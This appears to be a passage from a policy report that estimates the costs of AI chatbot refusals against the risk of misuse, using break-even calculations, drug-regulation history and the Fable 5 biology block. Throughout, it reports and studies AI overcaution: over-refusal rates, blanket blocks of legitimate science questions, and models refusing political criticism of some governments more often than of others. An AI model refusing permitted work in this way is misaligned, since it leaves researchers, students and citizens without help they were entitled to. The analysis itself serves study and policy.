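An analyst can measure the harm from refusing medical questions in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of that. In an invented example, a chatbot refuses to answer 100,000 people who ask about a symptom, and 10 of them see a doctor late as a result and lose 0.05 QALYs each. The total loss is half a QALY. If the analyst values a QALY at $100,000, the loss is worth $50,000, or 50 cents per refusal.

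The method assumes that a given gain in health is worth the same whoever receives it, and that someone can put a number on how bad each illness is. Disability advocates have long objected that the method assigns less value to extending a disabled person's life. For chatbots, the bigger practical problem is the figure of 10 late visits, because no study has yet measured how often a refusal causes a late visit.

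### What chatbots are worth to the people who use them

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it for AI chatbots by asking 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each sum.

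The median user would have accepted about $11. The mean, which is the area under the curve up to $500, was $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion a year for July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the growth over those months came from new users.

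The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value these tools very highly. A total cost has to use the mean, but the mean depends heavily on people whose valuations the survey measured poorly. About 12% turned down even $500, and the calculation assumes they value the tools at exactly $500. If they actually valued them at $5,000, the mean would rise by $540, to more than five times the published figure.

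Dividing the mean by the number of requests gives about 62 cents per request if the average user sends 200 a month (an invented number). That is probably too high for an elementary biology question, because the survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, and someone whom Claude refuses can still open ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear difference in value between people who used one tool and people who used several, which they take as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes for the average user.

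For a researcher who needs the strongest model, 62 cents is probably far too low. It also leaves out effects on everyone except the user. A biologist might accept $500 to work without AI for a month, even if the delay did far more than $500 worth of harm to future patients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their estimate excludes effects on other people, including changes in the rate of scientific discovery.

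Nobody in the survey had to give up their chatbot, and people may answer differently when the choice is real. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, instead infers value from votes between pairs of answers on LMArena. It estimates that surplus per user rose by 38% between July 2024 and July 2025 if people pick the best model for each request, and by 54% if they stay with one company. These percentages don't confirm the survey's dollar figures, because Caoui used an earlier survey estimate of $98 a month to convert them into money.

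Caoui's method could still help to value a fallback, where a weaker model answers the user. Improvements in the models' intelligence, as distinct from their tone and formatting, accounted for 71% of the gain in coding but only a little over half in practical guidance. A programmer therefore probably loses more from a fallback to a less intelligent model than someone who wants practical advice does.

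### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. People send 50 million requests a year on a blocked subject (*N*), and 99.9% of them are legitimate (*b*). Lifting the block would lower the refusal rate for legitimate requests by 50 percentage points (Δ*r*). Of the users refused, 80% find equal help elsewhere (*s*) at a cost of $0.20 each (*k*), and the rest lose $2 each (*v*). The cost formula from earlier then gives:

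- Legitimate requests newly answered: 50,000,000 × 0.999 × 0.5 = 24,975,000
- Average loss per request: 0.2 × $2 + 0.8 × $0.20 = $0.56
- Cost of the block, *C*: 24,975,000 × $0.56 ≈ $14 million a year

If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, these losses equal four minutes for a user who never finds help and 24 seconds for one who does, so the example doesn't exaggerate the cost of a refusal.

The developer can now calculate the break-even probability, the added chance of a given harm at which lifting the block costs as much as it gains. The expected harm is *H* = *M* × *q* × *D*, where *M* × *q* is the number of extra harmful events to expect each year and *D* is the damage from each. Setting *H* equal to *C* gives:

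Break-even *M* × *q* = *C* / *D*

For a rare event, this number is practically the same as a yearly probability. The table also shows the result if *v* is $200 instead of $2.

| Loss to a user who never finds help | Cost of the block per year | Break-even for a $10 million harm | Break-even for a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $14 million | 1.4 events a year | 1.4 in 100,000 a year |
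| $200 | $1 billion | 100 events a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |

A $10 million harm could be a large fraud or a serious break-in at a company. With *v* at $2, lifting the block is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 1.4 extra such events a year. The example implies that the system would newly answer about 25,000 harmful requests a year, if the block treats harmful and legitimate requests alike. Lifting the block is then worthwhile if fewer than about 1 in 18,000 of those requests leads to such a loss.

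People could disagree about whether that is likely, but they could also check, because frauds and break-ins leave victims, insurance claims and police reports. If lifting the block caused 1.4 identifiable events a year, the chance of seeing none in two years would be only about 6%. For a restriction on a bounded harm, a fairly rough estimate of *C* and a couple of years of records could settle the question.

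Decision-makers can't settle the $1 trillion case from experience in the same way. Even if lifting the block added a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, there would be about a 90% chance of a century passing without one. They must rely on estimates of the probability of an event that has never happened, and the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million can reverse the answer.

The cost of the block also includes unlikely but very large losses. The average *v* could be $200, the value of most of a working day, even if 99 in 100 of the users who never found help lost $2 and the other one lost $20,000. If the block had a 10% chance each year of preventing a treatment worth $10 billion to patients, that would add $1 billion to its expected annual cost. The comparison is therefore between a disaster and a breakthrough that are both unlikely, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

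The calculation is more useful when applied to part of a block. If elementary questions accounted for $10 million of the $14 million, answering only those would break even if it raised the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 1 in 100,000. Anyone who objected would have to argue that explaining cell division raises the chance by more than that, even though the same explanation is in any school library.

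### Evidence about the harm

For biology, the most direct evidence about *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds only because of the model's answer, is already dated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

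Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it.

With so few successes, though, the trial could not show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also tended to get further through each task. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task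 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Many participants were also novices at using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. On the other hand, the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete project.

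On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Much of the gap between the two studies could arise because laboratory work takes manual skill, which is hard to convey in a written answer. Participants in the laboratory trial, including those with AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An analyst who estimated *q* from the computer tests alone would probably overestimate it for a novice, but the laboratory trial provides little evidence about what an expert could do with a model.

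Developers have since become more worried about their own models. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances. In September, Anthropic reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 and known weapons, and judged "with some uncertainty" that it can't replace the experts needed to develop new ones either.

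These statements are hard to use in a break-even calculation. Anthropic describes the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". In the worked example, "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 a year, which favours keeping the block if *v* is $2, or 1 in a million, which favours lifting it. The overall risk also includes dangers that lifting the block wouldn't increase. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing it. Blocking public requests doesn't reduce that danger, so the danger shouldn't count against lifting the block.

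There is also evidence that people seek dangerous help from models. WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a report that Anthropic had caught unidentified users asking its models for help with research that might have produced a biological weapon. That rules out an *M* of zero, but it doesn't show how many attempts would have succeeded only with the model's help.

One of Anthropic's tests is evidence of both how dangerous a model might be and how much a refused scientist might lose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, which suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days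 without AI. If the scientists' time cost $500 a day, a block that prevented this work would cost roughly $35,000 per plan, far more than the $200 in the example. The exercise was small and had no comparison group without AI, so both conclusions are tentative.

### Ranges and sensitivity tests

With so much uncertainty, a single figure for *C* or *H* would be misleading. A developer should give each term a low and a high value, then change one term at a time to see which ones affect the result. The table does this for the worked example, starting from the $14 million estimate and using ranges that are also invented.

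| Term | Range | Cost of the block per year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are legitimate, *b* | 0.95 to 0.9999 | $13.3 million to $14.0 million |
| Fall in the refusal rate, Δ*r* | 0.1 to 0.9 | $2.8 million to $25 million |
| Share who find equal help, *s* | 0.95 to 0.5 | $7.2 million to $27 million |
| Cost of looking elsewhere, *k* | $0.05 to $1 | $11 million to $30 million |
| Loss without help, *v* | $2 to $200 | $14 million to $1 billion |

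The result barely changes with *b*, so a developer that wants a better figure for *C* would learn far more by studying what refused professionals lose than by labelling more requests. But *b* matters a great deal for harm. When *b* falls from 0.9999 to 0.95, the share of requests that are harmful rises 500-fold, and so does *M*.

Changing one term at a time can miss cases where several are wrong together, such as a low *s* and a high *v* among researchers. A developer can run the calculation separately for each group, and can also have a computer draw thousands of plausible combinations of the terms and count how often lifting the block is the better choice.

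Estimates of the expected cost of a rare harm can also depend heavily on how analysts combine expert opinions. Suppose that half of a panel puts the added risk at 1 in 1,000 a year and the other half at 1 in a million. The median could be anywhere between these figures, but the average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected cost of $500 million a year for a $1 trillion harm. Analysts should use the average if all the experts are equally credible, but it comes almost entirely from the more worried half. A single expert who gave a high enough probability could determine the result, so the developer should publish the individual estimates and the reasons for them.

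### Paying for better information

When the plausible ranges lead to opposite decisions, a developer can try to narrow them before it decides. Suppose it uses the panel's $500 million as the expected harm, and thinks the cost of the block is equally likely to be $14 million or $1 billion. On average the block costs about $508 million, so lifting it immediately would gain only $8 million a year. If the developer first found out which cost was correct, it could lift the block only in the $1 billion case. It would then gain about $500 million half the time, or $250 million on average. The information would be worth the difference, about $240 million a year.

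Research is cheap compared with that. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published a personal account by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. The researcher reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that its result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, because a good trial takes much longer than the days or weeks companies usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while this trial was under way.

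A developer can also run a small trial, lifting the block for a random group of users for a limited time. Lifting it for 1% of users for one month would carry about 1/1,200 of the added risk of lifting it for everybody for a year, or an expected harm of about $420,000 under the $500 million estimate. The developer would see how many legitimate requests arrive once people know that the system will answer, and it could survey the users afterwards to estimate *s* and *v*.

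The 1/1,200 figure holds only if attackers are no more likely than anyone else to be in the group. If they heard about the trial, they could open hundreds of accounts to improve their chances, so the developer should choose only from accounts that existed before it announced the trial. It could also begin with the requests that specialists consider least dangerous.

The proposal for twice-yearly trials depends on developers being able to reverse a release. If a later study shows that a model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can tighten them. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable where misuse is unlikely, but the METR post says this reasoning fails if the possible harm in those months is too great.

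A month without incident during a trial also wouldn't be evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, for the same reason that a century without one wouldn't be. A trial relaxation can show whether professionals come back and how much time they save, but not whether one of them will discover a drug or build a weapon. It reduces uncertainty about the ordinary part of *C* but leaves both tails almost as uncertain as before.

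### Costs without a common unit

Some losses, such as the loss of political speech, can't sensibly be converted into money. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* provides unusually direct evidence about political speech. The Board, which rules on disputes about what people may post on Meta's platforms, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems that criticised leaders and institutions in ten places. In five of these, including Saudi Arabia and Thailand, the authorities actively enforce laws against such criticism. The other five, including Chile and the United Kingdom, have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

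On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The difference varied widely between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
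| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where none of these laws applies. They used only two prompts for this part of the test and bypassed the apps most people use. They can't tell whether the pattern comes from training data, deliberate rules or something else. Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The results are good evidence that some models treat criticism of repressive governments differently, but they don't show that any company intended this.

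The wage method would assign each refusal a very low cost. Someone who wants a flyer criticising the king of Thailand can write one in 15 minutes, which is worth $7.50 at $30 an hour. Yet most people would object to a rule that made criticism of dictators harder than criticism of democrats, even if nobody lost more than 15 minutes. The Oversight Board treats political criticism as a right that companies have a responsibility to respect, and a company can't remove a right whenever users' losses are small enough.

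Harm to dignity is similarly hard to value. The man who felt "infantilized" when a chatbot wouldn't discuss his drinking lost perhaps a minute, but he was upset by how the system had treated him. A survey could ask how much money he would accept to go through it again, but some people would refuse to name a price and others would name an enormous one in protest, and neither response would measure the harm well.

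Valuing refusals in money can also hide who loses from them. If an analyst values time at each person's own wage, refusing a lawyer who earns $200 an hour counts twenty times as much as refusing a cleaner who earns $10. Survey values can also differ between groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that men's median valuation of chatbots was about $9 a month higher than women's, after allowing for other differences. A developer that used separate values for men and women would give a woman's refused question less weight than the same question from a man. Developers should use one value for each type of request, whoever sends it, and report separately how many refusals affect groups with few alternatives, such as students and people who can't qualify for verified access.

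Refusals may also make people less likely to believe real warnings. In the base-rate example, 98% of the blocked requests were legitimate. Someone who has seen 50 warnings and found 49 of them groundless would be sensible to ignore the next one, even if it is about two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed. False explanations probably make this worse. The Oversight Board found models claiming a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then writing the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. One way to measure this effect would be to test whether people who have met many wrong refusals are slower to follow a correct warning, but there seems to be little such evidence for chatbots so far.

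A developer should list these losses beside *C*, with the number of people affected, instead of omitting them or inventing a dollar value for them. It can then use the break-even method again. If the expected harm were $20 million a year and *C* were $14 million, lifting the block would be justified only if the unpriced losses were worth more than $6 million. That is $1.20 for each of the roughly 5 million requests in the example whose senders never find equal help. The decision-maker still has to judge whether the lost dignity or speech from a refusal is worth more than that, but this is much easier than valuing dignity in general.

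## Whether statistics can outweigh a vivid case

A single story can sway a decision more than a carefully calculated break-even probability. A developer might calculate that a block costs its users $14 million a year and keep it anyway because someone at the meeting described a poisoned water supply. Psychologists have compared the influence of stories and statistics for decades, mostly by asking people to give money to charity.

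### Identified and statistical victims

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will flood the post office with small change to save her. But if Massachusetts hospitals deteriorate for lack of a sales tax and slightly more patients die, he wrote, few people will cry or write a cheque. Refused users are nearly always statistical victims, like the patients, rather than identified victims, like the girl.

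Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) reported the best-known experiments on this difference in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some participants saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. On average, the first group gave $2.83 and the second gave $1.17.

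Half the participants had first read a short lesson about this imbalance. They gave Rokia $1.36, less than people who hadn't read it, and gave the statistical victims $1.26, hardly more. In another experiment, adding the figures to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. If the same holds for AI refusals, a developer could calm fears of an attack by quoting how rare attacks are, but this would not make anyone care more about refused users.

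Later research casts doubt on the whole effect. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in giving. The effect appeared only when researchers identified a single victim, not a group.

Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated two of the 2006 experiments under a plan registered in advance and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's collection. After allowing for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, they estimated the average correlation at 0.002. Another team repeated a similar experiment with 1,835 Americans and also found no effect.

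Both replications asked about hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues let people donate real money, which might explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a VU Amsterdam preprint reporting that the effect also failed to hold up in field experiments. A named victim may still move some people in some settings, but it isn't safe to assume that one will usually move people more than a statistic would.

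### How officials respond to stories

Unlike these donors, officials and product managers decide about other people's money and safety, have analysts to help them, and can lose their jobs over a mistake. Also, someone who might die in an attack next year is just as anonymous as a student who can't get an answer about toxicology. The attack is vivid because people can picture the event, so even a strong identified-victim effect wouldn't fully explain why blocks last.

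Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, surveyed 300 elected officials in Chile. Personal stories influenced their assessments of a public service, but statistics did not, and the officials also remembered the stories better. The effect was about as large among 1,325 ordinary Chileans, so experience in office did not seem to make officials less susceptible to stories.

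Stories also last longer in memory than statistics. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that a statistic's influence on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, and a story's by 32%. If both began with equal influence, the story would have two and a half times as much by the next day. A refusal rate presented the day before a decision may therefore count for little, so whoever presents it should do so at the meeting where people decide. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found in experiments that false stories kept influencing people after a retraction, but false numbers hardly did. A mistaken report of an AI-assisted attack could therefore help keep a restriction in place long after someone has corrected it.

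*When poignant stories outweigh cold* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade better than statistics when a threat is severe, concerns health or affects the listener personally. Statistics persuade better when the stakes feel lower or fall on others, as they do for most refused chemistry questions. An engineered epidemic is a severe threat to health, so statistics might work well for comparing two ways to narrow a block, but badly once somebody mentions such an epidemic.

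Officials do sometimes respond to evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of local officials in the United States. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort et al. told Brazilian mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, and their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send them. But reminder letters are cheap and people don't fear them, so a mayor whose letters failed would be unlikely to attract news coverage.

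### Omission bias and blame

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. Many were unwilling to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill, even when it would kill far fewer children than the disease. Jamison and colleagues (2020) replicated another classic experiment on omission bias, so the evidence for it is currently stronger than the evidence for the identified-victim effect.

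People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by failing to act. Once a block exists, this bias favors keeping it, because lifting it counts as an action. A person hurt by a newly permitted answer seems like the developer's victim, while a patient whose doctor couldn't get an answer seems merely unlucky. Before the block existed, the same bias would have worked against introducing it. If the block expired on a fixed date, the developer would have to act to keep it, and the bias might weaken or even reverse.

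People also avoid choices that could get them blamed. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Artinger and colleagues (2019) asked 950 managers in a public administration how often they had protected themselves by passing over the option they thought best for the organisation. On average, the managers admitted doing so in about a quarter of their most important decisions over the past year. Since most people are reluctant to admit this, the true share could be higher.

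The supervisor who refused to sign the insulin approval fits this pattern. He agreed with the evidence, so a better statistic would not have changed his mind. If managers at AI companies think the same way, more precise estimates of the harm refusals cause will achieve little until somebody can also blame the managers for that harm.

### Peltzman's estimate

Economists have had longer in drug approval than in any other field to test whether an estimate of hidden losses can compete with visible harm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress responded with a law that required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

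In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate what that law had cost patients. He used data from before 1962 to build a statistical model of how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, a drop his model did not predict. He then used sales figures to estimate how much patients would have valued the missing drugs beyond their price, and subtracted what they saved by no longer buying drugs that didn't work. He concluded that the net loss was like a tax of 5–10% on everything Americans spent on medicines.

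Peltzman estimated the value of treatments that were never developed, which is also the hardest loss to measure from a biology block. A developer could copy his approach by forecasting how many projects laboratories would have started without the block, but would need several years of records from before it.

Critics found serious weaknesses in the estimate:

- The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked.
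- Thalidomide probably made companies more cautious everywhere, whatever the law said, and chemists may have already made the easiest discoveries.
- If the missing drugs were mostly useless or minor variations on old ones, patients lost much less than the count suggests.
- Sales show what a drug is worth only if doctors and patients know how well it works. The law's supporters thought they often didn't.

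The British comparison suggests that the law caused part of the decline and so did real harm, though less than Peltzman claimed. Congress has kept the requirement. The photographs of children harmed by thalidomide were harder to dispute than Peltzman's model of what would have happened without the law.

### Setting the standard of proof by the cost of each error

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked a more useful question in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* Instead of judging the whole system at once, they calculated how strict the standard of proof should be for each disease. In simplified form, they chose the standard that minimises:

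Expected harm = (1 − *g*) × α × *A* + *g* × β × *B*

Here *g* is the chance that the drug works, α is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, and β is the chance that a working drug fails. *A* is the harm from approving a useless drug, including its side effects, and *B* is the harm from rejecting a working one. The full model also counts harm to patients during the trial.

The usual standard sets α at 2.5%. Suppose a trial is large enough that a working drug passes 90% of the time under that standard, so β is 10%. Raising α to 25% would cut β to about 0.5%. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the looser standard does less harm whenever *B* is more than about 2.4 times *A*.

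Isakov and colleagues estimated the harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best α was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual limit of 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this reckoning, the usual limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The results depend on the assumed harms and on *g*, but anyone who disagrees with those values can change them and recalculate α.

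A developer could likewise set a separate blocking threshold for each type of request. It would tolerate many more missed harmful requests about elementary biology, where each one adds little danger, than about making a toxin more stable. The developer would set *g* to the share of requests that are legitimate, which is usually far above the 50% in the example.

### How AIDS activists changed the rules

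Nobody could identify Peltzman's missing patients, but people with AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters organised by the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground under cardboard tombstones with messages blaming the agency for their deaths. The artist David Wojnarowicz wore a jacket with a message asking people to leave his body on the FDA's steps if he died of AIDS.

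The activists also taught themselves enough science to criticise the design of drug trials, and they won a voice in planning them, as Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996) describes. They could therefore bring officials specific proposals as well as anger.

In 1987, before the protest, the FDA made it easier for seriously ill patients to get some unapproved drugs. Within two weeks of the protest, it issued rules to speed up the testing of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. The "parallel track" policy, which became final in 1992, let people with AIDS who couldn't join a trial take a promising drug while the trial continued. The accelerated approval rule of the same year allowed the agency to approve a drug on indirect evidence, such as a rise in immune cells, if the manufacturer ran further trials to confirm the benefit.

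Drug companies and a White House that favoured lighter regulation also wanted faster approval, so activists weren't solely responsible for it. Activists also didn't always ask for speed. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before it approved saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug. Its members had seen early drugs disappoint, and they would suffer whether the FDA approved a bad drug or delayed a good one.

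Statistics sometimes outweigh moving stories. The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, but later trials found no improvement in survival. At a hearing in 2011, patients testified that the drug was keeping them alive. The agency's advisers still voted 6–0 to withdraw approval for that use, and the commissioner agreed. The officials had evidence from randomised trials, and a rule written years earlier required the manufacturer to confirm the benefit. Setting a threshold in advance for lifting a restriction could give an AI developer's statistics a similar advantage.

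### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug regulators start with trials that measure how often a medicine helps or harms patients, but AI developers have almost no comparable data on refused requests.

Regulators also know roughly how many people have pancreatic cancer and how long they usually survive, so Isakov and colleagues could estimate *B* from public records, but nobody has a register of people who would have used a blocked model for vaccine research.

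Unlike a drug's side effects, misuse of an AI system can change in response to the rules, because attackers study them. If a developer lifts a block after a trial period with little harm, attackers may try the system because the block is gone. A low rate of harm measured under the old rule can therefore be a poor guide to the rate under the new one, so the developer has to keep measuring.

Perhaps the most important difference is who takes the risk. People with AIDS wanted to try unproven drugs on their own bodies. A researcher who wants an answer about a virus is asking for a rule that could also endanger strangers who never agreed to the risk. The argument that won patients faster access applies fairly well to someone asking about their own medicine, but badly to requests that could help start an epidemic.

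### Better ways to present refusal costs

One remedy is to accompany each statistic with documented cases of refused users, but the evidence for it is mixed. Usher Institute's *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support* reports an experiment in which neither statistics nor personal stories in favour of a policy improved people's opinion of it. A story against the policy reduced support, but by less when people also saw favourable statistics. A developer might therefore gain more by putting a relevant statistic next to each story of an attack than by collecting stories about refusals.

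Documented cases also let decision-makers check what a number represents. "4,750 wrong blocks" could mean homework questions or cancer research. Each case should include the request, the specialists' reasons for judging it legitimate, what the user did next and how much time they lost. It should also include an estimate of how common such cases are, which Hugging Face's famous account of its refused security work lacked.

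Decision-makers may also respond better if they see both errors in the same unit. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal officials how much they would pay for hypothetical programmes that differed in how many people they helped and for how long. When a programme's impact doubled, the officials' valuations rose by only about 26%. The researchers then tried two aids:

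| Presentation | Rise in valuation when impact doubles |
|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 26% |
| With the yearly cost per person worked out | 44% |
| Two similar programmes side by side | 51% |

The percentages follow from the published elasticities of 0.33, 0.53 and 0.59. The cost per person added no information, since officials could have calculated it themselves. A table with *C* and *H* side by side, both in dollars per year, might help in the same way. However, these officials compared similar programmes, and nobody has tested whether the format still helps when one column contains lost working hours and the other a small chance of mass death.

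Putting everything in dollars also carries a legal risk. In experiments by Viscusi (2000), mock jurors tended to punish companies for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Companies that placed a higher value on each life faced larger damage awards, although a higher value should have made them more careful. A manager who knows this might prefer to have no calculation on file.

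The third remedy is to require developers to write an account of refusal costs each time they renew a block. The account could give the estimated number of wrong blocks, a range for *C*, the groups that lose most and the reasons for continuing, and carry the signature of the person responsible. This remedy addresses blame directly, because a named person would be accountable for keeping the block.

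Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability and found that its effect depends heavily on timing and audience. People think more carefully when they know beforehand that they must explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views towards it, and if they have already decided, they mostly defend the decision. The decision-maker should therefore know about the written account before choosing, and its readers should include someone outside both the safety team and the sales team. Regulators or lawmakers might also have to offer some legal protection for honest estimates, or companies will write accounts too vague to use.

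### When campaigners choose the stories

Answering one anecdote with another may reward whoever campaigns best. ACT UP had members who understood publicity and could get to Washington, while people with rarer or less familiar diseases had no comparable movement. If AI developers respond to moving cases, they may loosen restrictions that affect security researchers and software companies long before they help hospital pharmacists or students. People who want stricter rules can also hire publicists to promote cases that support their position.

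In *Anecdotes or Statistics?*, Bardhi and Bobkova model an advocate who must persuade a varied and sceptical public. People respond more strongly to a statistic, but single cases vary more, so the advocate is more likely to find one that looks very favourable. Under some conditions, the anecdote is therefore the better choice for the advocate, even though the listeners reason correctly.

Developers can remove much of this advantage by not letting advocates choose the cases. They could draw ten at random from the wrong blocks that specialists have already identified, and ten from confirmed cases of misuse. Most of the wrong blocks would probably be dull, which is useful to know. But ten random cases would usually miss rare, serious losses. If 1 wrong block in 100 costs someone $20,000, a sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including none of these cases. Developers should also include the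 worst confirmed case on each side, label it as the worst, and state how many cases they searched to find it.

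## How refusal figures have been used to narrow or keep restrictions

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case so far of a developer imposing an interim blanket refusal and later lifting part of it. Anthropic published figures at each stage and outside testers added their own, so we can examine how much those figures influenced the decisions.

### The June launch

Anthropic's classifiers had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When the company launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it widened the block to most requests about biology and chemistry and had the weaker Opus 4.8 answer them instead. Anthropic said it did this because it worried that well-resourced attackers would use its models for very risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

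One of its tests involved a type of virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It outperformed software built for protein work, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. Someone could use the same ability to design a dangerous virus.

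The launch therefore tightened a restriction despite known over-refusal. Anthropic also reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, but that figure covers sessions on all subjects, so it is of little use for judging the biology block.

Outside testers found much higher rates on scientific work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%.

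Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.2%, the second best of any model. The score fell to 55.6%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. The safeguards therefore blocked at least 38% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered about that many correctly. So for exam questions, the block was very broad but did little harm to users who had the fallback.

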